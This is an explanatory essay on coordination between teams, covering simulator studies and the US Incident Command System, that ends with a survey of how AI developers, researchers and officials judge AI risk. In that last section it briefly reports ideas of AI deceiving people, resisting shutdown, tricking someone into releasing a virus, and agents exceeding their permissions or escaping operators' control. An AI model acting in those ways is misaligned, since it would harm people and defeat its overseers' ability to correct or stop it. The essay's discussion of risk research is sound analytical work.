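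Loyalty to one's own team makes this kind of failure more likely. *Identity Asymmetries* (2023) reports that teams performed better jointly when they shared more information with each other. In a second study, based on a written scenario, people who identified mainly with their own team had instrumental motives for dealing with other teams, meaning they wanted something from them. An emergency nurse with this attitude would phone the surgeons to ask when they can take the patient, but might not think about what the surgeons want to know. A written scenario can only show how people expect to behave, but the result seems plausible. Luciano et al. (2018) describe the problem as a paradox, since an organisation wants strong teams but also needs them to work as parts of a larger system.

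### When work between teams matters most

Marks and colleagues tested when work between teams matters more than work within them. They put 184 students into 46 systems, each with two pairs who flew fighter aircraft on a simulator. One pair had to destroy enemy aircraft and the other had to destroy weapons on the ground. Together, the two pairs also had to protect six friendly computer-controlled aircraft. The members of a pair could always hear each other, but they had to flip a switch to talk to the other pair.

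Each system flew three 15-minute missions, with 20 minutes to plan before each. In one mission, each pair could reach its targets without the other. In another, one pair had to clear a path before the other could attack. In the most demanding mission, the enemy aircraft and ground weapons were so close together that both pairs had to attack at once. The students felt they needed the other pair about equally in the two easier missions, so the researchers combined them.

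The table shows how strongly expert ratings of the students' work correlated with the system's score.

| Rated work | Easier missions | Demanding mission |
|---|---|---|
| Within the air pair | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Within the ground pair | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Between the pairs | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Planning beforehand | 0.27 | 0.15 |

When Marks and colleagues analyzed the ratings of teamwork within and between pairs together, teamwork between pairs predicted performance only in the demanding mission, and teamwork within pairs predicted it only in the easier ones. An ambulance crew bringing in a patient with a sprained ankle can therefore concentrate on its own job, but when the patient is a bleeding cyclist, much more depends on how well the crew works with the hospital.

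Joint planning predicted performance only in the easier missions, although the researchers had expected it to help most when the pairs depended on each other most. They suggest that some systems planned only for each pair's own targets, that others made plans too rigid for a harder fight, and that pairs in constant contact could plan as they went along.

The measure of planning may also be flawed, because the raters relied on an interview with one person, the air pair's pilot, who was the system's formal leader. A pilot could describe an excellent plan that the other three had not understood, and their confusion would do the most damage when everyone had to attack at once.

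### Training the leaders

DeChurch and Marks (2006), in *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, trained leaders to manage the links between teams. Each of their 64 multiteam systems had six students: an air pair, a ground pair, and two leaders who could watch both aircraft and talk to everyone but could not fly or shoot. Each system had to destroy four enemy bases with targets both in the air and on the ground, so neither pair could destroy a base alone.

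All the leaders learned how to read a mission briefing, make a plan and follow the aircraft on a screen. Half of them also received strategy training, which taught them the order in which the two pairs should act in four likely situations. For example, if an enemy plane was flying near some tanks, the air pair had to shoot it down while the ground pair slowed down, flew low and waited. Half of the leaders received coordination training, which taught them to tell each pair, during the mission, what the other was doing. Some leaders received both kinds of training and some neither.

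| Leaders' extra training | Rated coordination between pairs (1–5) | Actions in the right order (0–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.46 | 8.94 |
| Coordination only | 2.52 | 9.67 |
| Strategy only | 3.03 | 9.56 |
| Both | 3.75 | 11.88 |

Strategy training explained 20% of the variance in the expert ratings and had a clearer effect than coordination training. Neither kind of training changed how well the two members of a pair worked together, so the leaders seem to have improved only the coordination between pairs. Because DeChurch and Marks assigned the training at random, this is good evidence that leaders can improve coordination between teams.

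It is less clear whether the training improved results. Better-coordinated systems destroyed more bases, but strategy training had a correlation of only 0.03 with the number destroyed. Coordination training had a correlation of 0.22, which was not quite statistically significant.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit of strategy training for performance. Strategy training correlated at 0.43 with rated coordination, which correlated at 0.45 with performance. If coordination improves performance that much, training should correlate with performance at about 0.43 × 0.45, or 0.19. The observed correlation was 0.03, but with 64 systems that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.27, a range that includes 0.19.

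### How a leader's model reaches the teams

Murase and colleagues reanalysed the same 64 systems to find out whether mental models explain how leaders improve coordination. They focused on one kind of teamwork model, which covers how whole teams should interact. Everyone had to put nine actions by the two pairs in the right order for each of four imagined situations. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 4 against a standard set by the simulation's designers.

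The leaders averaged 3.63. Members of the flying pairs averaged 2.34 before they met the leaders and 2.83 after they heard the plan for the final mission, but they had also flown another practice mission in between.

Leaders with more accurate models gave clearer plans (standardised coefficient 0.25), and members who heard clearer plans had more accurate models (0.28). Systems whose members had more accurate models coordinated better (0.29), and systems that coordinated better destroyed more bases (0.50).

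All four links were statistically significant, but their combined effect is very small. The product of the coefficients is about 0.01, so a pair of leaders whose models were one standard deviation more accurate than another pair's would be expected to improve performance by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation through this route. Leaders' accuracy had a raw correlation of 0.24 with performance, just short of significance, so accurate leaders may help in other ways, such as by correcting the pairs during the mission. The study supports the idea that leaders pass their models to the teams through plans, but it doesn't show that this affects performance much.

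The test also measured the accuracy of mental models, not their similarity. The simulation's designers had decided the right order for the teams to act in, so a leader could learn it and pass it on. In a real emergency, the leaders may first have to work out the order themselves, and they may disagree.

### When direct contact does harm

A system of six students in one room is about the size of a single surgical team. In *Coordinated Action in Multiteam Systems*, Davison, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2012) studied 233 larger systems, each with three specialised teams of six, in an exercise that combined features of laboratory and field research.

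They found that teams could harm performance by coordinating directly with one another. Coordination by system leaders and boundary spanners, the people who link a team to the others, improved performance only when it centred on the team most critical to the task. If only surgery can save the cyclist, that is the surgical team. Boundary spanners should tell the surgeons what they need to know and get the other teams to fit in with them. Smooth cooperation between the ambulance crew and the emergency department will help her much less if it doesn't get her to the operating room sooner.

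The finding seems to conflict with the flight simulator experiments, in which better coordination between pairs was associated with better performance. System size may explain the difference. The table shows how many pairs of people could talk to each other in each kind of system.

| System | Pairs within teams | Pairs across teams | Pairs across teams with one linking person each |
|---|---|---|---|
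| Two teams of two | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Three teams of two | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Three teams of six | 45 | 108 | 3 |

Direct contact among four people takes little time. With 18 people in three teams of six, there are 108 possible pairs across teams, and each conversation takes two people away from their own team's work. Two people can also make a sensible arrangement that the third team never hears about. If each team has one person who handles contact with the other teams, there are only three connections, and those three people may be able to keep track of everything the teams have agreed.

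Overload of this kind is a plausible explanation for the harm, but there are others. Teams may call each other more when the system is already in trouble, in which case poor performance causes the contact. The flight simulator raters also judged how well the pairs worked together, and teams in a large system can have a lot of contact without any of it being good.

Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, studied what happens when component teams do the planning in 210 systems, each with three specialised teams of six. Decentralised planning made teams more proactive and led them to aim higher, which helped performance. But it also led to excessive risk-taking and coordination failures, which did more harm than the benefits could offset.

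The 2013 result suggests that the advice to involve members in planning, which suits a single team with a loosely structured problem, does not apply to a system of teams. Each team can make an ambitious plan that depends on the others doing what it expects, without anyone checking whether they will. The two large studies share three authors and the same basic design, so they are probably not fully independent evidence.

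Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems* that hierarchy both helps and hinders these systems. They point out that researchers usually assume a multiteam system should have a formal leadership team at the top.

### Who needs to share a model

These studies suggest that only the people who link the teams may need to share a detailed model of how the teams fit together. Three people can compare their expectations in a few minutes, while 18 would need a long meeting to reach the same understanding, and most of what they learned would never affect their own work.

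The main evidence against this comes from Murase and colleagues' analysis, in which the accuracy of ordinary members' models also predicted coordination. But those members were tested only on which team should do what before the other acts, and didn't have to know how the other pair flew its aircraft. Ordinary members may therefore need a simple model of the order of events, while the linking people may need a fuller one that includes what each team needs, what could delay it and how to respond to a delay. Nobody has tested this directly. A good experiment would give the same joint briefing to everyone in some systems and only to the linking people in others.

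Murase and colleagues propose a similar approach in two steps. The leaders first agree among themselves on the timing and order of the teams' actions, and each then explains the agreement to their own team. This makes use of members' loyalty to their own team, because people accept a message more readily from someone in their group. However, leaders who spend too much time with other groups can start to look like outsiders to their own members and lose credibility.

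Relying on a few linking people also makes their mistakes more serious. On the Vincennes, one coordinator's false report of a descent misled several people who could have checked it. If the only person who speaks to the surgeons has misunderstood the patient's condition, everyone in the operating room may start with the same misunderstanding. A sensible rule would be to let anyone contact another team directly about an immediate danger and to send everything else through the linking people.

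### What to plan together

If this is right, several teams preparing for an emergency should plan fewer things together than the members of one team would. In the cyclist's case, a paramedic, a senior emergency nurse and a surgeon could agree on what every handover must include, which signs mean that a patient should go straight to surgery, and who phones whom. They should also agree on which team the others will adapt to at each stage. Each team can plan its own work, since the paramedics, for example, don't need to know how the surgeon will clamp an artery. This might keep some of the initiative that Lanaj and colleagues found in decentralised planning.

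The teams also need a way to change the plan, because in an unfamiliar emergency the critical team may not be the one everyone expected. Suppose the cyclist turns out to have a dangerous chemical on her clothes. Decontamination now has to come before surgery, so the surgeons' preparations have to wait. The three linking people could agree in advance to speak as soon as anyone learns something that changes the order. That would cover this case even if none of them had thought of chemicals. It also takes account of the rigid plans in the flight simulator, where teams that depended heavily on each other got little from planning in advance.

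### Teams without a common employer

In all these experiments, the researchers brought the teams together and set the overall goal. In the flight simulator studies, they also appointed the leaders. The teams' own goals competed a little, since a pair that helped the other put its own aircraft at risk. But no employer had told either pair to keep information from the other, and nobody would lose money or a job if the system succeeded.

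Some field research suggests that links between teams matter, though much of it comes from single organisations. DeChurch and Marks cite a 1992 study by Ancona and Caldwell, in which product development teams that did more to coordinate with other groups received better ratings from outsiders. They also cite work by Pinto, Pinto and Prescott (1993) in health care, where units that reported more cooperation also thought the work had gone better. The second finding is weaker, because people who are pleased with a result may remember everyone as cooperative. Niler and colleagues also found, in pooled data, a somewhat stronger link between team cognition and performance in teams that depended heavily on outsiders.

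The literature covers systems that cross organisations mostly through individual cases. A 2014 book from the National Academies Press on soldiers' working environment discusses Task Force Phoenix, the US-led mission that trained the Afghan army. The mission's teams came from four organisational or national settings, which gave them competing priorities. Murase and colleagues mention the FBI and the CIA, which failed to share what they knew before the 11 September 2001 attacks. Both agencies wanted to prevent attacks, so a common distal goal was evidently not enough to make them share information.

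*Leading Multiteam Systems in Polycrisis Conditions* (2025), a Center for Creative Leadership guide for managers facing several crises that feed into each other, describes a more encouraging case. Teams specialising in technology, regulation, social questions and economics worked together to make telemedicine easier to get when public health depended on it. The Center earns income from training leaders and chose a successful example, so the case shows that such cooperation is possible but not how often it works or why this effort succeeded.

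Some teams also compete for the thing they are supposed to produce together. Luciano et al. give the example of rival laboratories that still share with each other. A person who links one laboratory to another may understand perfectly what the other needs and have a good reason not to provide it. More accurate models would not solve that problem, and might even help each side predict what it can get away with withholding.

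Even when all the teams want the same outcome, somebody has to decide which team is critical and make the others fit in with it. A hospital director can do this for two departments. Fire, police and ambulance services that answer to different authorities have no such person, which is one reason many accept an imposed command structure when they respond together.

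## The Incident Command System as a common structure

US emergency services accept the Incident Command System as their command structure. It sets standard roles, terms and reporting lines for agencies that respond together. Californian fire agencies designed it after a disaster in which they all tried to cooperate but mostly got in each other's way.

In September 1970, wildfires broke out from the Oakland hills to the Mexican border. Within 13 days they killed 16 people and burned more than half a million acres, according to *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a timeline by FIRESCOPE, the partnership that developed the system. *The Incident Command System* (Cole, 2000) describes a confused response. More than 70 fire departments sent crews or equipment to a single fire. Engines from the north and south of the state passed each other on the same motorway, heading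 for fires hundreds of miles away. The agencies had different equipment names, radio frequencies and codes, and rules about how many people one officer should supervise. When a fire crossed a boundary, nobody had settled who was in charge on the other side.

The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* adds that too many people reported to one supervisor and that unclear or missing objectives were "probably the worst problem."

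In 1971 Congress funded research into a better system, and seven agencies joined the work the following year. They agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, and by 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California were using the system widely. That year the U.S. Forest Service, the federal agency among the seven, approved adopting it throughout the service by 1985. The federal government began requiring others to use the system only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2004, under a presidential directive described in the reference article *Incident Command System*, the Department of Homeland Security made it part of a National Incident Management System, which all levels of government had to use.

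### Five functions and a written plan

Every incident, large or small, has the same five functions. Command sets the objectives and priorities. Operations does the work on the ground. Planning collects information, tracks who is at the scene and prepares the plan. Logistics provides food, fuel, radios and medical care for the responders. Finance records hours and costs. A safety officer, who reports to the commander, can stop any unsafe act.

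Each person has one supervisor, and each supervisor has a limited number of subordinates, usually three to seven. If each supervisor has five subordinates, the four layers below the commander contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 people. Including the commander, those 781 people could form 304,590 pairs, but nobody has to deal regularly with more than six others, a supervisor and five subordinates. This prevents much of the overload that seems to harm large systems when every team contacts every other.

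Common terms also save time. A commander who asks for a strike team of engines gets five engines of the same type, a leader and a shared radio channel, whichever agency sends them.

A large incident also has a written action plan for each operational period, often 12 or 24 hours, that lists the objectives, assignments, radio channels and known hazards. Supervisors brief their people on it at the start of the shift. The plan works like a leader's briefing to a single team, except that responders get a new one every shift.

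### From one engine to several agencies

At a small fire, one person can carry out all five functions. Fire Engineering's *The Model Incident Command System Series* describes a captain who sized up a fire, made the plan and directed the crews. He also handled logistics by having a second pumper supply water, and finance by sending it away when he no longer needed it, which saved the department money.

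Suppose that a similar captain is the first to reach a grass fire beside a railway, and that the fire keeps growing.

| Stage | Responders | Change in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | One engine | The captain is the commander and does everything |
| 1 p.m. | Five engines | A chief takes command, and the captain leads one side of the fire |
| Evening | Twenty engines and two aircraft | The chief appoints heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance, who prepare a written plan for the night |
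| Next morning | The fire enters a national forest and a railway tank car leaks | County, forest and environmental officials form a unified command |
| Day four | Two engines watch for flare-ups | The sections close and one officer takes command again |

Under the Incident Command System, a fire captain's authority can shrink within an hour, but he has trained for his new job. A crew from 300 miles away can arrive at night, check in, and learn who its supervisor is and which channel to use. The chief in command fills only the posts that the fire requires, so the structure grows and shrinks with the incident.

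On the second morning, no single agency has legal authority over the whole incident. In a unified command, each agency with legal authority over part of it supplies one representative. The representatives agree on one set of objectives and one plan. A single head of operations carries out the plan, and each firefighter still has one boss.

Choosing the representatives can be awkward. *Unified Command at Wildfires*, published by Fire Engineering, includes one contributor's recollection of a 1991 railway spill that put chemicals into the Sacramento River. When someone asked a room full of officials who thought they should be in charge, more than 60 raised their hands. The group eventually settled on representatives of the county sheriff, two state agencies and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, plus the commander of the first management team to arrive.

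Information can also be lost at each change of command. The chief can take over from the captain in one sentence, but learning what the captain knows about the wind, the nearest water and the crew behind the ridge takes longer. Cole quotes critics who call these transitions "blueprints for the loss of information". He also retells the story of a fire chief who gave orders as an "advisor" for an hour and a half before formally taking command, so his subordinates effectively had two bosses.

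### The ready-made part of a shared model

The Incident Command System gives responders much of a teamwork model before they meet, but far less of the taskwork model, because nobody can know in advance what the fire will do.

| What responders need to know | Settled in advance | Settled at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | The duties of each post | Who fills it |
| Whom to report to | One supervisor each | The supervisor's name and channel |
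| What a word means | A common vocabulary | Terms for anything new |
| What is happening | Who collects and maps the information | Where the fire is and where it is going |
| What matters most | Lives come before property | Whether the crews defend the town or the hospital road first |

The last two rows matter most in an unfamiliar situation. The system assigns someone to map the fire, but that person can get the map wrong. The plan then gives everyone the same wrong map, and good reporting lines spread it quickly, much as one false report of a descent spread through the Vincennes. A safety officer with separate authority to stop work provides some protection if that officer looks at the fire as well as the map.

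### How crews bend the structure

Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied one fire department to find out why the Incident Command System, despite its hierarchy, coped well with volatile emergencies. They identified three reasons: officers changed the structure as the incident changed, let crews improvise within limits, and worked to keep people's understanding of the situation up to date.

Officers can change the structure in other ways besides adding posts. People switch roles when the work shifts, and whoever knows most about a problem can make the decision, even if that person has a low rank. At the railway fire, for example, a firefighter who once worked with chemicals might in practice decide how close crews may go to the tank car, while the chief remains in command. If an approach fails, officers can pull everyone back and start again with a different arrangement.

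Improvisation works under similar conditions. A crew may cut a hole where no procedure calls for one if this serves the objective and endangers nobody else, and if the crew tells its supervisor. Crews that know the plan's purpose can judge for themselves whether an improvisation is acceptable, which is another reason to explain orders.

These findings fit the experiments on adaptation, in which teams did better after a change if they revised their models and interacted in new ways. But the study covered only one department, so its explanation of why the system worked there is tentative. The firefighters used the structure constantly, and people who first used it in a disaster might follow the organization chart rigidly or ignore it.

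### What users and reviewers think of it

Cole, an assistant chief in California's forestry and fire department, sent a questionnaire to 206 current and former members of the state's major incident teams, and 122 replied. On average, the respondents had spent almost 27 years in the fire service and had used the system for almost 18 of them, so many could compare it with what came before. They rated 16 of its features from 1 (maximum weakness) to 10 (maximum strength). The table shows some of the averages.

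| Feature | Rating |
|---|---|
| Predefined hierarchy | 8.80 |
| Uniform terminology | 8.73 |
| Action plans | 8.68 |
| Handing over command | 7.50 |
| Bringing in agencies other than fire services | 6.84 |
| Consistency between users | 6.61 |
| Bringing in non-governmental groups | 6.27 |

Every feature scored above the midpoint of 5.5, but the veterans who rated them had risen to senior posts within the system and may have felt loyal to it. Loyalty would raise all the scores, so their ranking is more informative than their level. The veterans rated what insiders share highest and dealing with outsiders much lower. Cole concludes that the system's main strength is alignment among people who already know its rules.

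Jensen and colleagues reviewed the literature on the Incident Command System, which they call scant but widening, and found that it suggests the system may be of limited use. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes the disagreement between evaluations to three causes: researchers disagree about what kind of system it is, they study disasters of different sizes, and agencies put it into practice differently.

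The last cause makes the evidence especially hard to interpret. Cole cites critics who say that, for some fire departments, using the system just meant that somebody was in charge. If such a department handles a flood badly, we learn little about the full system. But advocates can't blame every failure on bad implementation, because a system that few agencies manage to use properly has a serious practical defect.

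After the unrest in Baltimore in April 2015, reviewers at Johns Hopkins University found deficiencies in the city's training in and use of the Incident Command System. They recommended that the police follow its basic principles on chain of command and span of control. The federal requirement to use the system was then 11 years old. Domestic Preparedness, which quotes the review, criticizes agencies for paying more attention to meeting federal conditions than to whether people can do the jobs.

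### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, about a year and a half after the federal rule. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a select committee of the US House of Representatives, concluded that command and control broke down at all levels of government, delaying relief. The committee blamed failed communications, poor awareness of the situation, and a shortage of trained people.

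Two of those causes concern things the system can't supply in advance. For example, a person assigned to map the flooding can't find out which streets are under water if the telephones they need are down.

*Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* gives a much more favourable account of the neighbouring state. State and federal officials there formed a unified command and extended it down the chain of command, so people at lower levels also made decisions jointly. The article proposes four tests for membership: authority, presence in the same place, parity and a common understanding. The last test suggests that members need to share some of the mental model from the start, rather than rely on the unified command to produce it.

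The contrast with Louisiana is encouraging but proves little about unified command, because the states differed in other ways. In New Orleans the levees failed and most of the city stayed under water for weeks, while the storm surge in Mississippi drained away. The two states also had different officials, with different relationships with the federal government.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) drew on a wider range of cases, covering nine disasters to which the federal government had sent urban search and rescue teams. They called the system a partial solution that works best when its users belong to a community, the demands are routine for them, and few new groups and ways of working emerge during the disaster. They doubted that the government could organise all disaster management around it.

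However, all three conditions would help responders under almost any system. People who know each other and face a familiar job might coordinate well with a different chart or without one. To find out what the system itself adds, researchers would have to compare similar groups with and without it. For instance, they could randomly assign agencies to use either the system or their own arrangements in the same simulated disaster.

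Donald Moynihan examined similar events, including California wildfires, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and Katrina. His *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* treats the system as a "hierarchical network". The commander sits at the top, but the people below still work for separate organisations that can contest an order or withdraw their staff. In a 2009 article, he argued that trust therefore has to supplement formal control. Trust takes time to build, so agencies that meet only at disasters start without it.

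Groenendaal and colleagues cite Bigley and Roberts, Buck and colleagues, and Moynihan as supporters of central command, and contrast them with scholars who would decentralise decisions. This exaggerates the disagreement, because all three works describe a hierarchy that depends on improvisation, familiarity or trust.

### Crises that are mainly about knowledge

Unlike wildfire responders, who usually know what they are fighting, responders early in an epidemic may have to find out what the disease is and how it spreads before they can choose a sensible objective. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adapted the Incident Command System for this kind of work.

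The five functions still apply fairly well when an agency is tracing an infection, since it needs people to collect information, find supplies and record costs. Authority is harder to arrange, because the person who understands the newest laboratory result may be a junior scientist, and a commander can't order the experts to agree. A computer intrusion raises similar difficulties. The attacker may also be reading the responders' messages, and the affected systems may belong to companies outside any public chain of command. In both cases, planning may become the main function, though at most fires it is a supporting one.

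A unified command also has no automatic way to break a tie. Fire agencies can usually manage without one because they agree that lives come first, and their remaining disputes are about roads, crews and money. Organisations that disagree about what to protect could fill every post in the command structure and still have no shared objective for their plan.

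## How AI developers, safety researchers and officials understand AI risk

An emergency caused by an AI system would bring together people who have no common commander and may not agree on what to protect. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would know the most about the system. Safety researchers, some of whom work for those companies, study how AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. Officials hold the legal powers. Each group needs some idea of what the others consider dangerous to predict what they will do.

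### Which harms, and how likely

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project, ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18%, because about a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

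83% of them were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The lower figure is a little odd, since anyone who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction would seem to have good reason for concern. Some may expect people to cause the catastrophe by misusing AI, and others may not take their own estimate literally.

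Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the sample probably underrepresents frontier developers, whose staff now publish less at these venues. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers found the 12 through their own contacts, and many of them work on safety, so the interviews can't show what a typical engineer at these companies believes.

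Experts from a wider range of fields also see serious risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 of them about 24 risks. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, and competition between developers or states as the most severe. The paper also cites an estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament that the chance of human extinction from AI this century is roughly 3%.

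These estimates are easy to confuse. The table adds one from Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic. He also calls the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers (median) | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No limit |
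| Saeri and colleagues' experts (mean) | 21.5% | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 5 years |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years |
| Tournament forecasters | About 3% | Extinction | This century |

The highest figure is for the least severe outcome. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost alone. An official who reads "21.5%" and a safety researcher who says "over 10%" could therefore each think the other is exaggerating.

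### How soon, and what would count as evidence

AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the median date by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reported a median of 2047 from 2,778 researchers. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is presumably a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't hold a settled forecast. Estimates of extinction risk depend less on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and the other gave 10%.

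The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares when three groups expect AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In spring 2026, the median expert said 2030, the median member of the public said 2037, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, said 2028. Company leaders expect faster progress than most experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the institute's earlier results, reports that leaders of frontier developers predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

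The experts also disagree widely with each other. The most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected a tenth. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study of 25 researchers, finds a similar split over whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

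If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to such forecasts because a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project in effect replies with a scenario in which a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks this would probably fail because one wrong step ruins the whole process.

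Khlaaf's objection to the bare prediction is fair, but several steps in Larsen's scenario can be tested separately. Researchers can measure whether models deceive people or resist shutdown, and how much they help a novice in a laboratory. It would help if the two sides wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds.

### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find the beliefs behind these differences. Their answers formed two clusters, one describing future AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off, and the other as an agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement with some of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does scientific and technical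 research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

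All three groups think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and none thinks safety work wastes time. They disagree most about whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Their second-largest disagreement is over whether people could turn the system off, which they would need to agree on in an emergency. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

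Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with basic concepts in AI safety. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

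That correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed. With 87 people spread over four texts, the survey could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little evidence that a good briefing alone would persuade sceptics.

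### Who should act

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. People who agree on who is responsible may still disagree about what those groups should do. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

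In July 2026, more than 1,250 AI researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes the letter as begging the US government to slow AI down, but the wording it quotes is milder. The letter says society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. Signatories who want that option do not necessarily want a slowdown now.

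Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September. He called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, agreed. Irving thought this was too little, because companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could simply stop. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, says no single company or country can solve the problem. Irving and Wolfe are both very worried, but they would expect different things from a developer in a crisis.

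Governments are also divided. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026) says that the US administration preferred to shield the industry from regulation. It adds that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In September, President Trump announced plans for an AI force, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules.

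Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that if the people who build AI are clear about its dangers, Europe should be too. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*, reports that she invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace of AI development. But the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in computing power, so an official in Brussels could sincerely cite either policy as the Commission's view.

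Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what people believe. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, claims that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Officials, too, have reasons to choose their words carefully, because they answer to voters and negotiate with other states. Anonymous surveys avoid some of these pressures, but AI Impacts and Field surveyed researchers, and a view that is common among researchers may be rare among officials.

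### Words, facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about what words mean. "Loss of control" can mean that an AI agent did something nobody authorised, even if its operators soon stopped it. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano is quoted warning of something much worse, a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control." In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit working on AI risks, describes a third scenario, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI without any single incident.

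Suppose a developer phones a ministry and says, "We've lost control of an agent." The developer may mean that a program is running on a server it shouldn't have reached. An official who has read Christiano may take this as an emergency and alert ministers immediately, while one who has read Krueger may take it as a gradual problem and suggest a meeting next month. Fire agencies had similar problems until they agreed on terms such as "strike team".

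A joint exercise could narrow this kind of difference quickly. The three groups could agree on separate terms for an agent that has exceeded its permissions, one its operators can't currently stop, and one that nobody knows how to stop. They would also need to practise applying the terms, because people can read the same definition and disagree about what meets it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small, informal poll from October 2026 that gave 103 researchers a definition of AGI. Of these, 22% said AGI already exists, while most of the others expected it later.

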